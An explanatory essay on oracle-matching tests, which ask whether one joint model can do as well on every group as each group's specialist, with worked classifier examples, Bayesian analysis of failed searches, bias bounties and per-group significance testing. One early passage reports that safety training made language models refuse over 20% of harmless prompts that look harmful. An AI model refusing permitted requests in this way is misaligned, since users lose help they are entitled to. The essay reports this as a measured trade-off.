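# What oracle-matching tests can and cannot show about trade-offs between groups

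## What is an oracle-matching test?

A machine-learning model usually serves several groups at once, such as patients of different ages or the different kinds of request that people send to a chatbot. Developers often change the training to help a group that gets poor results, and then find that another group gets poor results instead. They can use an oracle-matching test to find out whether this trade-off was avoidable. They train the best model they can for each group alone, then look for a single model that does as well on every group as that group's own specialist. If they find one, the trade-off was avoidable. If they don't, there may be no such model, or the search may have failed to find it.

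*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated data to study a popular fairness technique that gives some training examples more influence than others so that group membership carries no information about the outcome in the weighted data. In one set-up, the event of interest (a disease, say) occurred in 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of the majority, and a logistic regression missed a larger share of the majority's cases. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the minority, whose share of missed cases rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so checking it alone would not have revealed the minority's worse results.

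Language models show the same pattern. In the experiments of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training led two mid-sized models to resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but it also raised their refusal rate on harmless prompts that look harmful to above 20%. Concentrating on whichever group does worst can also hurt the others. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models on several reasoning tasks, describes how the tasks that are not currently the worst end up under-trained. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, observe more generally that optimizing a shared predictor for one group often makes it worse for others. The oracle-matching test is meant to distinguish the cases where this happens from those where it doesn't.

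### Groups, losses and oracles

A small artificial example from Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, contains everything the definitions need. A model has to predict a yes-or-no outcome for 101 people, and the outcome depends only on sex and age:

| Group | People | True outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | all negative |
| Young men | 25 | all positive |
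| Old women | 25 | all positive |
| Old men | 27 | all negative |

Each row is a *group*, a set of inputs, users or tasks on which someone measures performance separately. The *loss* is a number that goes down as predictions get better. Here it is the fraction of a group that the model gets wrong. A *joint model* is a single model that has to serve all the groups. An *oracle* is the best model that anyone has obtained for one group alone. Papers on language models call it a specialist. For instance, *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) starts from the fact that reinforcement learning can turn one language model into several specialists, in mathematics, coding or following instructions, while users need one model with all of these skills.

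In the example, the oracle for young women always outputs "negative" and the oracle for young men always outputs "positive". Each makes no errors on its own group. Its performance on the other groups doesn't matter, because it serves only as a benchmark.

The *excess loss* of a joint model on a group is its loss there minus the oracle's loss there. Subtracting the oracle's loss accounts for the fact that some groups are harder to predict than others, whatever the model. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) predicted cardiovascular disease in a US health survey, using three groups of participants with different sets of measurements. They estimated the lowest achievable loss at 0.323 for one group, 0.285 for another and 0.251 for the third. A joint model with a loss of 0.33 on all three would have an excess loss of less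 than 0.01 on the hardest group and about 0.08 on the easiest, so it would have much more room to improve on the easiest group despite its equal losses.

In symbols, write f for the joint model, h_g for the oracle of group g, and L_g for the loss on that group. The excess loss is L_g(f) − L_g(h_g). The joint model is a *match* if

L_g(f) ≤ L_g(h_g) + ε for every group g,

where ε is a small tolerance that the developers state in advance. The words "for every group" carry most of the weight, since a model can do well on average and still fail this condition badly on one group. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, formalized this goal for learning theory, and *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) has the inequality in nearly the same form, with the lowest loss that any model in a benchmark set can reach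 in place of the loss of a trained oracle.

Using one tolerance, ε, for all groups is a convention, and sometimes a poor one. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting income from age in North Dakota. The best model for non-white workers improved on guessing the average income by roughly ten times as much as the best model for white workers did. The joint model that minimized the largest excess loss achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but did worse for white workers than guessing the average. An ε that looks strict for one group can therefore be larger than another group's entire possible improvement, so it makes sense to compare ε with each group's possible improvement before accepting a match.

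It may seem simpler to keep the oracles and send each person to the right one. This works when the groups are few and separate. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, points out that it breaks down once groups overlap or become too numerous to list: an older patient at a particular clinic belongs to the group of older patients and to the group of that clinic's patients, and the best models for the two may disagree. (The "oracle" in that title is a training subroutine, which is a different use of the word.)

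### Moving the errors around

Suppose first that the joint model has no information about sex or age. It then cannot distinguish between the 101 people, so the best it can do is answer "negative" for everybody. It misclassifies 50 people, including every young man and every old woman.

An obvious correction is to add a term for sex and a term for age. The model now computes a score,

score = b + s·(male) + a·(old),

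where "male" and "old" are 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't, and it answers "positive" when the score is above zero. With the best choice of b, s and a, the errors fall from 50 to 24. All 24 are young women, whom the cruder model had classified correctly. Helping two neglected groups has produced a new one.

No choice of the three numbers avoids this. Young women have the score b, young men b + s, old women b + a, and old men b + s + a. The scores of young women and old men add up to 2b + s + a, and so do the scores of young men and old women. If the model classifies young men and old women correctly, both of their scores are above zero, so this shared total is positive. Young women and old men then cannot both have scores at or below zero, so the model misclassifies at least one of those two groups. It misclassifies the whole group, because everyone in a group has the same score.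 Misclassifying the smallest group, the 24 young women, causes the fewest errors.

A developer who notices this might double the weight on young women, so that each mistake about them counts twice. Giving them up now costs 48. Giving up the young men or the old women costs only 25, and the errors move to one of those groups, say the young men. Doubling the weight on young men raises their cost to 50 and moves the errors to the old women. Doubling that weight too moves them to the old men, who still cost 27. If the developer then doubles the weight on old men as well, all four groups count double, the cheapest group to sacrifice is the young women again, and four rounds of correction have led back to the starting point. (This arithmetic assumes training that minimizes the number of errors directly. Logistic regression minimizes a smooth substitute and can settle elsewhere.)

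What does help is one more term, which applies only to people who are both male and old:

score = −1 + 2·(male) + 2·(old) − 4·(male and old).

The scores are −1 for young women and old men, and 1 for young men and old women. With equal weights and the same data, the model makes no errors on any group, so it matches all four oracles exactly. The earlier trade-off was a *fixable misspecification*, meaning it came from a choice someone could change. Here the choice was the form of the model. In other cases it may be the reward or loss, the weights on the groups, the inputs or the training.

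Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that a linear model with group corrections should have a correction for each combination of attributes. But in one of their six clinical datasets, a logistic regression with separate sex and age terms disadvantaged old men, and giving each combination its own term fixed that but disadvantaged old women instead. That model may have been unable to improve for one group without getting worse for the other, or some further change may have helped both. The two results are compatible with either explanation, and most developers face the same uncertainty when they encounter a trade-off.

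### A frontier belongs to a model class

The four-group example had a different answer for each kind of model. The name for a kind of model, in this sense, is a *model class*: the set of models under consideration, which the inputs, the architecture and the size together determine. Within a class, the *Pareto frontier* consists of the models that nobody can improve for one group without making them worse for another, at least while staying inside the class. The example has three classes and three quite different frontiers:

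| Model class | Pareto frontier | Fewest errors |
|---|---|---|
| No sex or age information | Two models: "negative" for all, or "positive" for all | 50 |
| A sex term and an age term | Four patterns of error, each with one whole group wrong | 24 |
| The same, plus a sex-by-age term | A single pattern with no errors | 0 |

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) includes this dependence in its definition of the frontier, which is always that of a given family of classifiers. The paper uses the term "Utopia point" for the point where every group has its lowest achievable loss at once. Han and colleagues call it the ideal point. A match is a joint model at this point or within the tolerance of it. In the top two rows of the table, no model in the class reaches this point, while in the bottom row it is the entire frontier.

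A *genuine frontier* is a case in which no model in the stated class matches every oracle, so at least one group must do worse than its oracle. The middle row is a genuine frontier because the argument about the scores rules out every setting of b, s and a. It is also a fixable misspecification for anyone who is free to add a term. The two descriptions are consistent because they refer to different sets of permitted models, so the claim that "these groups compete" is incomplete unless we know which models were allowed. A hospital that may not use sex as an input, or a company that has to fit its model onto a phone, can face a real conflict that would disappear under looser constraints.

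The oracles and the joint model need not come from the same class either. All four oracles in the example are constant answers, so they belong even to the smallest class in the table, but only the largest class contains the model that matches them. Okoroafor lets the joint predictor lie outside the class that supplies the benchmarks, because different groups may have different best models, and that class may contain no single model good enough for all of them.

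### The steps of the test

With these terms in place, the procedure is short.

1. Name the groups, the loss and the tolerance ε.
2. State the model class for the oracles and the model class for the joint model, including which inputs each may use.
3. Train an oracle for each group on that group's loss alone, and record how well it does on new data from the group.
4. Search the joint model's class for a model that does well on all the groups, varying the weights and the training method.
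5. Compute the excess loss on every group and compare the largest one with ε.

The model with only a sex term and an age term has an excess loss of 1 for young women and 0 for everyone else. Because the largest excess loss is 1, the model does not match the oracle even under a generous tolerance. Adding the sex-by-age term reduces all four excess losses to 0.

A joint model that passes step 5 is a *witness* because it proves that a match exists. If no model passes, the developers know only that this search did not find one. The four-group example is unusual because a few lines of algebra show whether a match exists in the smaller class. Such an argument is rarely available for a large neural network.

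### The same test in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning a model is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and developers judge it by its *return*, the total reward it collects (usually with later rewards counting for less). The groups are then different tasks, or different versions of an environment, and the loss is lost return. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a quantity of this kind, the expected regret. For a policy π in a version θ of the environment, which they call a level, it is

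G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return. The policy that attains the maximum is the oracle for that level, so regret is already an excess loss, and a match is a policy whose regret is at most ε on every level. Their illustration is a mouse in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. A policy that always runs to that corner has no regret on the usual levels and a great deal on the levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

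The model class matters here as much as before. In their main analysis, the policy can observe which level it is in, and every possible policy is allowed. The class therefore includes a policy that plays each level perfectly, so a match is certain to exist, though it may be hard to train. When the policy has only partial information, they have to allow for the least regret that any fixed policy can reach, which may be more than zero.

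Some comparisons in robotics come close to an oracle-matching test. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares policies trained on a single task with policies trained on many tasks at once, and reports that the single-task experts had a slightly higher success rate on average. An oracle-matching test would need the success rates for each task, because a small average gap could come from a small shortfall on every task or from one task on which the multi-task policy does far worse than the expert.

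## Why does a match count for more than a failure to match?

One matching model, called a witness, is enough to prove the *existential* claim that some model in the class matches. The claim that no model matches is *universal*, so failed attempts prove it only if they cover every model in the class.

The philosopher Karl Popper made this asymmetry central to his account of science. No number of white swans can conclusively verify that all swans are white, but one black swan would refute it. One example can verify a claim that something exists, but failing to find one doesn't refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that someone who fails to see a unicorn in one place has not shown that there are none elsewhere. Popper objected to counting "unicorns exist" as a scientific claim because nobody could definitively show that it is false.

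The claim that some model in this class matches is easier to refute than the claim that unicorns exist, because the developers have stated which models they allow. In the four-group example, the class without sex or age information contains only two models, so a developer who tries both and finds no match has proved that the class contains none. The class with a sex term and an age term has infinitely many settings, so ruling them all out took algebra.

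Without a full list or a proof, even a thorough search can mislead. Take the class that also has a sex-by-age term, with the score

score = b + s·(male) + a·(old) + c·(male and old),

and suppose that a developer tries every combination of −1, 0 and 1 for the four numbers. There are 81 combinations, and none of them matches the oracles. But b = 0, s = 1, a = 1 and c = −2 gives scores of 0 for young women and old men and 1 for young men and old women, which is a perfect match, since the model answers "positive" only above zero. The developer missed it because one number was one step outside the range. For a neural network, trying everything is out of the question. A small one with a million 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings.

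### What exactly has failed?

Developers who expect to find a match assume at least three things: that some rule using only the permitted inputs does as well as every oracle, that the architecture can express that rule, and that training finds it. If the search fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, using a dispute about polarized light, in which the vibrations keep to one direction. F. E. Neumann had assumed that they run parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarization. O. Wiener worked out that, if so, two overlapping beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He ran the experiment, saw no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. Duhem objected that Wiener's prediction had also relied on the rest of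 optics, including the assumption that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré had shown that anyone who measured intensity by the average potential energy instead could keep Neumann's hypothesis and accept Wiener's result.

A developer who concludes from a failed search that the groups compete is making Wiener's inference. In the four-group example, the best model with only a sex term and an age term misclassifies the 24 young women. With the sex-by-age term added and a search over −1, 0 and 1, the best model the developer finds misclassifies the same 24 people. The architecture causes the first failure and the search causes the second, but the losses are identical for every group, so a developer may not be able to tell from them which was at fault.

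What the developer may claim depends on which assumption failed. If the stated architecture can't express a matching rule, models with that architecture face a genuine trade-off between groups, but if only the training failed, there is none.

Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer what is wrong from the state of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each piece. Machine-learning developers are somewhere in between. In the four-group example, they could write down the matching coefficients by hand and confirm, without training, that the architecture can express the rule. But they can do this only when they already know a rule that works, and with large models they usually don't.

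### How much evidence is a failure?

A failed search still has some value as evidence. In terms of probability, absence of evidence is evidence of absence, despite the common saying. An essay on the website Read the Sequences explains that if seeing something would make a hypothesis more likely, then failing to see it must make the hypothesis less likely, because the original probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after seeing it and after not seeing it. The effect may be strong or very weak, depending on how likely the observation was if the hypothesis is true.

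For an oracle-matching test, that likelihood is the *power* of the search, the probability that it finds a matching model if one exists. Write p for the probability of a genuine frontier before the search and w for the power. If the frontier is genuine, the search is certain to fail. If a match exists, it fails with probability 1 − w. Bayes' rule then gives

P(genuine frontier, given failure) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − w)).

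If 100 of 200 cases like the developer's have a genuine frontier and a match exists in the other 100, p is 0.5. A search with a power of 0.3 would fail in all 100 cases with a genuine frontier and in 70 of the others. Of those 170 failures, 100 come from cases with a genuine frontier, so a failure raises the probability of a genuine frontier from 0.5 to about 0.59. A search with a power of 0.95 would miss only 5 of the matches, and a failure would raise the probability to 100/105, or about 0.95.

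The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Someone who thinks large networks can nearly always serve every group might begin at 0.1, and someone who has seen many persistent trade-offs might begin at 0.9.

| Probability of a genuine frontier before the search | After a failure with power 0 | With power 0.3 | With power 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
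| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

If a weak search finds no match, the optimist and the pessimist still disagree almost as much as before about whether there is a trade-off. A match would lower both of their probabilities of a trade-off to zero, provided that the losses and the oracles are sound. A failure cannot raise either probability to one unless the search was certain to find any match that existed.

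Developers can easily overestimate the power of a search. If each of the four coefficients in the example can take any whole value from −2 to 2, there are 625 combinations, and exactly one of them matches. A developer who tries 188 of them at random has a search with a power of only 0.3, and would have to try 594 to reach 0.95. The search over −1, 0 and 1 had no power, so its 81 failures were not evidence against a match. With a real model nobody can count the matches, so developers have to estimate the power, for instance by planting a known match and seeing how often the search finds it.

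### Why ten failures are not ten pieces of evidence

A developer with a weak search will want to repeat it. If ten searches each had a power of 0.3 and their failures were independent, the chance of all ten missing an existing match would be 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.03. If the probability of a genuine frontier started at one half, ten failed searches would raise it to 0.97, which is higher than a single failed search with a power of 0.95 would raise it.

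But ten training runs that differ only in their random starting points are far from independent, because they share an architecture, a dataset and a training method. For illustration, suppose there is a 50% chance that this method can't reach the match from any starting point, and that otherwise each run finds it with probability 0.6. One run still has a power of 0.3, but the probability that all ten miss an existing match is just over 0.5. Ten misses therefore raise the probability of a genuine frontier only to about 0.67, and a thousand more would not noticeably increase it. To raise it further, the developer has to try something that could succeed where the shared method can't.

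Search planners at sea have the same problem. In June 2009 an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic, and after two years of unsuccessful searches the French investigators asked a team of statisticians where the wreck was likely to be. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they used Bayes' rule to account for each failed search. In one, ships had listened for the acoustic beacons attached to the plane's two flight recorders. The team estimated that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash, and that the ships had a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 0.92 chance of detecting at least one. If the beacons survived or failed together, the second added nothing and the chance was 0.72. The team gave more weight to the second possibility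 and settled on 0.77.

The ships had heard nothing. In 2011, a new search found the wreck after a week, in an area the ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators tested a recovered beacon, and it gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area as ruled out.

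Stone and colleagues were more cautious about the first days after the crash, when aircraft and ships looked for floating debris and found none for almost six days. They calculated the chance of missing the debris on each leg of each flight and multiplied these chances together. The result made such a long run of failures seem unlikely, so they assigned a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason. This capped the power of the whole search at 0.3, no matter how many flights it included. The ten training runs need the same correction.

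Unlike a match, a wreck certainly exists, so searchers who fail in one place should think it more likely that the wreck is somewhere else. Developers who fail to find a match should think it more likely that the match is elsewhere in the class, and also more likely that there is none. Suppose they start with a probability of 0.5 that no match exists, 0.25 that one exists among models like those they usually train, and 0.25 that one exists only among quite different models. They search the familiar models with a 0.9 chance of finding any match there, and fail. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities are now 0.65 for no match, 0.03 for a match among the familiar models and 0.32 for a match only among the others. Even a good search of the familiar models therefore leaves a substantial chance that a match exists among models nobody has searched.

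### Certificates and bias bounties

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, built a procedure around the same asymmetry. A *bias bounty* resembles the bug bounties that software companies offer. An organization publishes a model and rewards outsiders who find groups on which it does worse than it could. Each participant submits a pair: a rule g that picks out a group, and a model h that does better on the group than the current model f. If g makes up a share μ of the population and

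L_g(f) − L_g(h) ≥ Δ, with Δ greater than zero,

the pair is a *certificate of suboptimality*. Here h does the job of the group's oracle, and Δ is a lower limit on f's excess loss against it.

Participants have to supply the better model because a high loss alone doesn't prove that anyone could do better. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the example of blurry photographs, on which a model may do badly because nobody could do well. Checking a pair is much easier than finding one, since the organizers only need to compare f and h on data they have held back. The amount of data they need grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so they can check a great many.

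In a bias bounty, one certificate proves the existential claim that some pair improves on the current model. The universal claim, that no pair improves on it, is true only if the model is *Bayes optimal*, which means that it predicts as well as the available inputs allow on every input. The framework allows every possible model, so the class always contains a Bayes optimal model, which matches the oracle of every group that the inputs can identify. A match therefore always exists, but the organizers don't know whether their current model is Bayes optimal.

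When the organizers accept a pair, they use h for the members of g and keep f for everybody else, with a repair step to protect earlier groups that overlap with g. This lowers the loss over the whole population by at least μ·Δ. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and they accept only pairs for which μ·Δ is at least some threshold τ, they can make at most as many updates as the starting loss divided by τ, which is no more than 1/τ, because the loss can't fall below zero.

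In the four-group example, suppose the starting model answers "negative" for everybody and τ is 0.2. The starting loss is 50/101, or about 0.495, so there can be at most two updates. One participant submits "young men" with a model that always answers "positive", which removes 25 errors and reduces the loss by about 0.25. Another does the same for old women, which reduces the loss to zero. In this case everyone can see that the model is optimal, because the loss can't be lower than zero.

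Usually the lowest achievable loss is above zero and nobody knows what it is. When acceptable submissions stop, the organizers therefore can't tell whether the model is optimal, to within the threshold, or the participants have failed to find an improvement that exists. Globus-Harris and colleagues argue that nobody can do better in general, because realistic amounts of data and computing aren't always enough to show that a suboptimal model is suboptimal.

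Even the good ending guarantees less than it may seem to, especially for small groups. With a threshold of 0.01, a group that makes up 2% of the population could still have an excess loss of 0.5, because 0.02 × 0.5 only just reaches the threshold. The optimum also depends on the inputs. If the model has no information about sex or age, "negative for everybody" is already Bayes optimal in the four-group example, so the bounty would end before the first update with all 50 errors remaining.

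Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version with 83 students in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams started with an error rate of 28.0% and reduced it to 17.0% with two updates, a model for men and a model for women. Thirteen further updates brought it down only to 16.7%. It would have been reasonable to think that there was little left to find, but the last of these updates concerned a group on which the current model was wrong 56% of the time and the new one 32%. The group made up just 0.09% of the data, so such a large shortfall had hardly affected the overall error. (Some of the improvement may have been luck, since this trial left out the safeguards against overfitting to the held-back data.)

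*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports on a larger trial, held in 2023. Over about a month, 45 teams of students tried to improve a shared model that predicted people's incomes from US census data. They submitted 6,914 pairs, and the organizers accepted twenty, from eleven teams. One team made the first seven updates, and later improvements were hard to find. The thousands of rejections are limited evidence that the final model was close to optimal, because 3,137 of the submissions came from one team's automated brute-force search. Failures from one program, like training runs that share a method, are not very independent of each other.

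The shared model also seemed to have room for improvement. Its error on the test data was 17,010.49, close to the 17,012.32 of the best model a team had built alone, but Globus-Harris and colleagues found that the top teams' models made substantially different predictions from the shared one. When two models have the same squared error but make different predictions, neither is optimal, because averaging their predictions gives a lower error. (If the true value is 50 and the models predict 40 and 60, each has a squared error of 100 and the average has none.) Unless the disagreements were very small, averaging the shared model with the best team's model would have beaten both, though perhaps not by enough to pass the organizers' threshold. The teams' difficulty in finding late improvements was therefore weak evidence that none were left.

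## What has to be true for a match to be conclusive?

A match rules out a genuine frontier only if the oracles are good and the measured losses are accurate. In the four-group example, suppose the oracle for young women is so poorly trained that it always predicts "positive" and misclassifies all 24 of them. The model with only a sex term and an age term misclassifies the same 24 people and nobody else, so its excess loss is zero on every group and it passes the test. Yet no model in its class can classify all four groups correctly. With a better oracle, the developer would have noticed the conflict.

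### Small groups tend to have weak oracles

Real groups are often too small to train a good specialist, a model that learns only from that group's data. In *To Pool or Not To Pool*, Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024) simulated three groups that made up 75%, 20% and 5% of the training data. A yes-or-no outcome depended on 15 inputs, with true coefficients of 0.3 in the largest group, 0.1 in the middle one and 0.2 in the smallest. The researchers trained a separate logistic regression for each group and others on the pooled data, then compared them all on 20,000 new examples per group.

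On the two smaller groups, the pooled models almost always had a lower loss than each group's own model, even though pooling mixes in data from groups with different coefficients. A model trained on few examples also fits their accidental features, and adding data from other groups reduces this overfitting. The smallest group's own model did better only with the largest training set, which included about 1,638 examples from that group.

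A group's oracle should be the model with the lowest loss on that group, whatever its source, even if it was trained partly on other groups' data. A developer who instead used the separately trained models as oracles would find that a joint model can beat them on the smaller groups, but only because better models for those groups were available.

### Estimating how good an oracle could be

Konti and colleagues choose their benchmarks by comparing 14 candidates for each group of patients, seven of which also learn from other groups' patients. One candidate ignores the measurements and always predicts the average rates, one is a joint model, and the other twelve are linear models and small neural networks with different training data and weights.

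Picking the candidate with the lowest loss and reporting that same loss would make the oracle look too good, because that loss is usually a little low by chance. Konti and colleagues therefore use *nested cross-validation*. They split a group's patients into five parts and set one aside. They compare the candidates within the other four parts, train the winner on all four, and measure its loss on the part they set aside. They repeat this for each part and average the results.

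On average, an estimate of this kind is provably no lower than the loss of the best model the candidates could represent, because a model trained on some patients can't be expected to do better on new patients than the best model of its kind. Overestimating is dangerous for an oracle-matching test because it makes the oracle easier to match.

Konti and colleagues then lower each estimate by a margin for noise. They resample the measured losses with replacement 4,000 times and see how much the average varies. The margin is half the width of the interval that contains nearly all of these averages. In their health survey experiment, this margin lowered the three groups' benchmarks by 0.016 to 0.034.

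The margin is called a "heuristic correction" because it is not a confidence bound on the lowest achievable loss. Resampling shows how much the average loss might change with different test patients, but not how far the trained models are from the best possible one. If all 14 candidates learned badly from too little data, the average loss could be stable and still much too high.

The margin can also make the benchmark too hard to match. In one experiment, it lowered the benchmark for a Swiss hospital with 123 patients from 0.237 to 0.027. To match that, a model would have to give the true outcome a probability of about 97% for a typical patient. Matching such a benchmark would be impressive, but we would learn almost nothing from a model's failure to do so.

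In a simulation where Konti and colleagues could calculate the lowest achievable losses, the smallest of four groups had only 30 training examples. The separately trained models had an excess loss of 0.83 over the true optimum on their worst group, and the joint model had 0.64 on its worst group. For comparison, predicting the average rates for everybody gives a total loss of 1.10. Someone who could compare the joint model only with the separately trained models would have thought it did well, and would not have known how much better both could be.

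Errors in the benchmarks matter less when the goal is only to train a joint model. Konti and colleagues prove that only the differences between these errors affect the worst excess loss, so if every benchmark is 0.05 too high, the best joint model is still the same. In an oracle-matching test, however, the same error could turn a failure into a match.

Some conclusions hold even when the oracles are weak. Suppose model A is better for young patients, model B is better for old ones, and a third model does as well as A on the young and as well as B on the old. Then the hospital doesn't have to choose between A's advantage and B's, even if both models are poor. The hospital needs good oracles only to support the stronger claim that no group has to give up any performance it could have had.

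### Showing a match on every group

Developers measure losses on a sample, so they need a rule for deciding when the joint model is close enough to the oracle. The lack of a statistically significant difference isn't enough, because the less data they collect, the more likely they are to miss a real difference. Suppose the loss is the share of wrong answers, and exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of examples. With 100 test examples, a joint model that is really 5 percentage points worse than the oracle would show no significant difference about two times in three.

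Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is about as good as an existing one. They use a *non-inferiority trial*, which the FDA, the US drug regulator, covers in its guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). The researchers assume that the new drug is worse by more than a stated margin unless the data rule this out. *The Non-Inferiority Margin* explains that choosing the margin is a clinical and ethical judgment, which the designers must make before the trial. The tolerance ε plays the same role in an oracle-matching test. These trials also face the problem of weak oracles. A new drug that is no worse than a useless one may also be useless, so the existing drug must already have been shown to work.

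For each test example in a group, the developers subtract the oracle's loss from the joint model's loss. If the n differences have an average of d and a standard deviation of s, the joint model passes on that group when

d + 1.645·s/√n < ε.

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the excess loss, so a joint model whose true excess loss is exactly ε would pass only about 5% of the time.

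A match requires a low excess loss on every group, so the joint model has to pass every one of these tests. Each test can stay at the 5% level, although researchers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter to avoid false positives. If the joint model truly falls short on one group, it can pass overall only by passing that group's test, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other groups there are.

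True matches often fail when they have to pass on every group. If there are ten independent groups and a true match has a 90% chance of passing on each, its chance of passing on all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance is higher if the groups share many people, because the tests then tend to pass or fail together. The developers can raise the overall chance to 90% by collecting more data. The table shows how much they need if ε is 0.01, the two models are equally accurate, and only one of them is right on 10% of examples.

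| Groups | Chance that a true match passes, at 90% per group | Examples per group for a 90% chance overall | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 35% | 15,600 | 156,000 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 22,300 | 2.2 million |
| 524,288 | practically zero | 45,000 | 24 billion |

The number of examples per group rises slowly, but the number of groups can rise very fast. The last row shows the case where developers define groups by every combination of 19 yes-or-no attributes.

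A better test would not remove the problem. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues studied how to check that a model which uses personal attributes is more accurate for every group than a generic model without them. They compare against the generic model instead of an oracle, but they also have to decide whether the worst of many differences is acceptable. They proved a lower limit on the error of any test, assuming equal numbers of examples per group and a required gain of 1 percentage point. With 8 billion examples, one for each person on Earth, the limit rises from 13% with 18 attributes to 97% with 19. (This error must be the sum of the false-pass and false-failure rates, since tossing a coin would be wrong only half the time.) With 50,000 examples, a more realistic number in medicine, they recommend using at most three attributes,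 which make eight groups.

These limits describe the worst case. For any test, there is some pair of situations, one where every group gains and one where some group loses, that the test can't reliably tell apart. Developers who know more about their data may do better. But a single badly served group is still hard to find among half a million, because many well-served groups will look just as bad by chance.

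### The best of many candidates is partly lucky

The 5% limit on false matches applies to one joint model that the developers chose before looking at the test data, but a search for a witness may involve dozens. Suppose 36 joint models each fall just short on one group, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 84%.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found that selecting the best of many prompts can account for an apparent improvement. They tested 36 prompts meant to help a language model recognize toxic comments about eight groups of people, such as religious or racial groups. They measured accuracy on the group the model handled worst, and the best prompt beat the original by 1.9 percentage points. Using resampling, they estimated that if none of the prompts were better than the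 original, the best of the 36 would still appear to gain 2.7 points on average. Luck alone would therefore typically produce a larger improvement than the one they observed.

Selection doesn't explain every gain. On a second task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the best prompt gained 3.8 points. Luck alone would give an average gain of 1.4 points, and it gave at least 3.8 in only about 1% of resamples. Developers can check whether selection explains a gain by doing a calculation like this one, or by choosing a joint model on one set of data and testing it once on another.

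Marchenko and Somov also found a real gain that was hidden in the worst-group score. On toxic comments in six languages, one prompt improved accuracy by 6.1 points on Amharic, previously the worst language. German accuracy fell slightly, within noise, and German became the new worst language. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Developers who report only the largest excess loss can miss progress in the same way, so it makes sense to report the excess loss for every group.

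The number of groups affects whether a match is conclusive, even when the groups are random. When Marchenko and Somov treated the test data for the sentence task as a single group, 17 of 22 prompts showed significant gains. When they split the same examples at random into ten groups, typically none did. The prompts and their answers had not changed, but each group had only a tenth of the data. A developer who divides a test set more finely should therefore expect to confirm fewer true matches.

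### What a match leaves open

Even a well-tested match doesn't show what had been wrong before, because developers have usually changed several things by the time they find a witness. In the four-group example, suppose a developer adds the sex-by-age term and doubles the weight on young women, and the new model matches every oracle. The developer can find out which change mattered by undoing them one at a time. If the model still matches without the extra weight but not without the extra term, the term mattered. This can mislead when either of two changes would have been enough, because undoing only one has no effect, so the developer has to undo both.

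The same change may also fail on other models. Marchenko and Somov took four prompts that had significantly helped the worst group on Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, and tried them on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains carried over to either model, and in three of the eight cases the prompt made that group's results significantly worse.

A match also does not show whether the joint model had to be larger than the individual oracles. If the inputs reveal which group a person belongs to, developers can always combine the oracles into one model, with a rule that applies the right oracle to each person. This model matches the oracles by construction, but it is as large as all of them combined.

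A joint model can be such a bundle without obviously being one. Konti and colleagues consider models in which each group has its own first stage and all groups share the second. They prove that, if the shared stage is flexible enough, the first stages can send each group's data to a separate region, where the shared stage treats it exactly as that group's specialist would. A match by such a model doesn't show that the groups can share a limited amount of capacity. A company that needs its model to fit on a phone has to look for a match at that size, for example by training one small language model to imitate several specialists.

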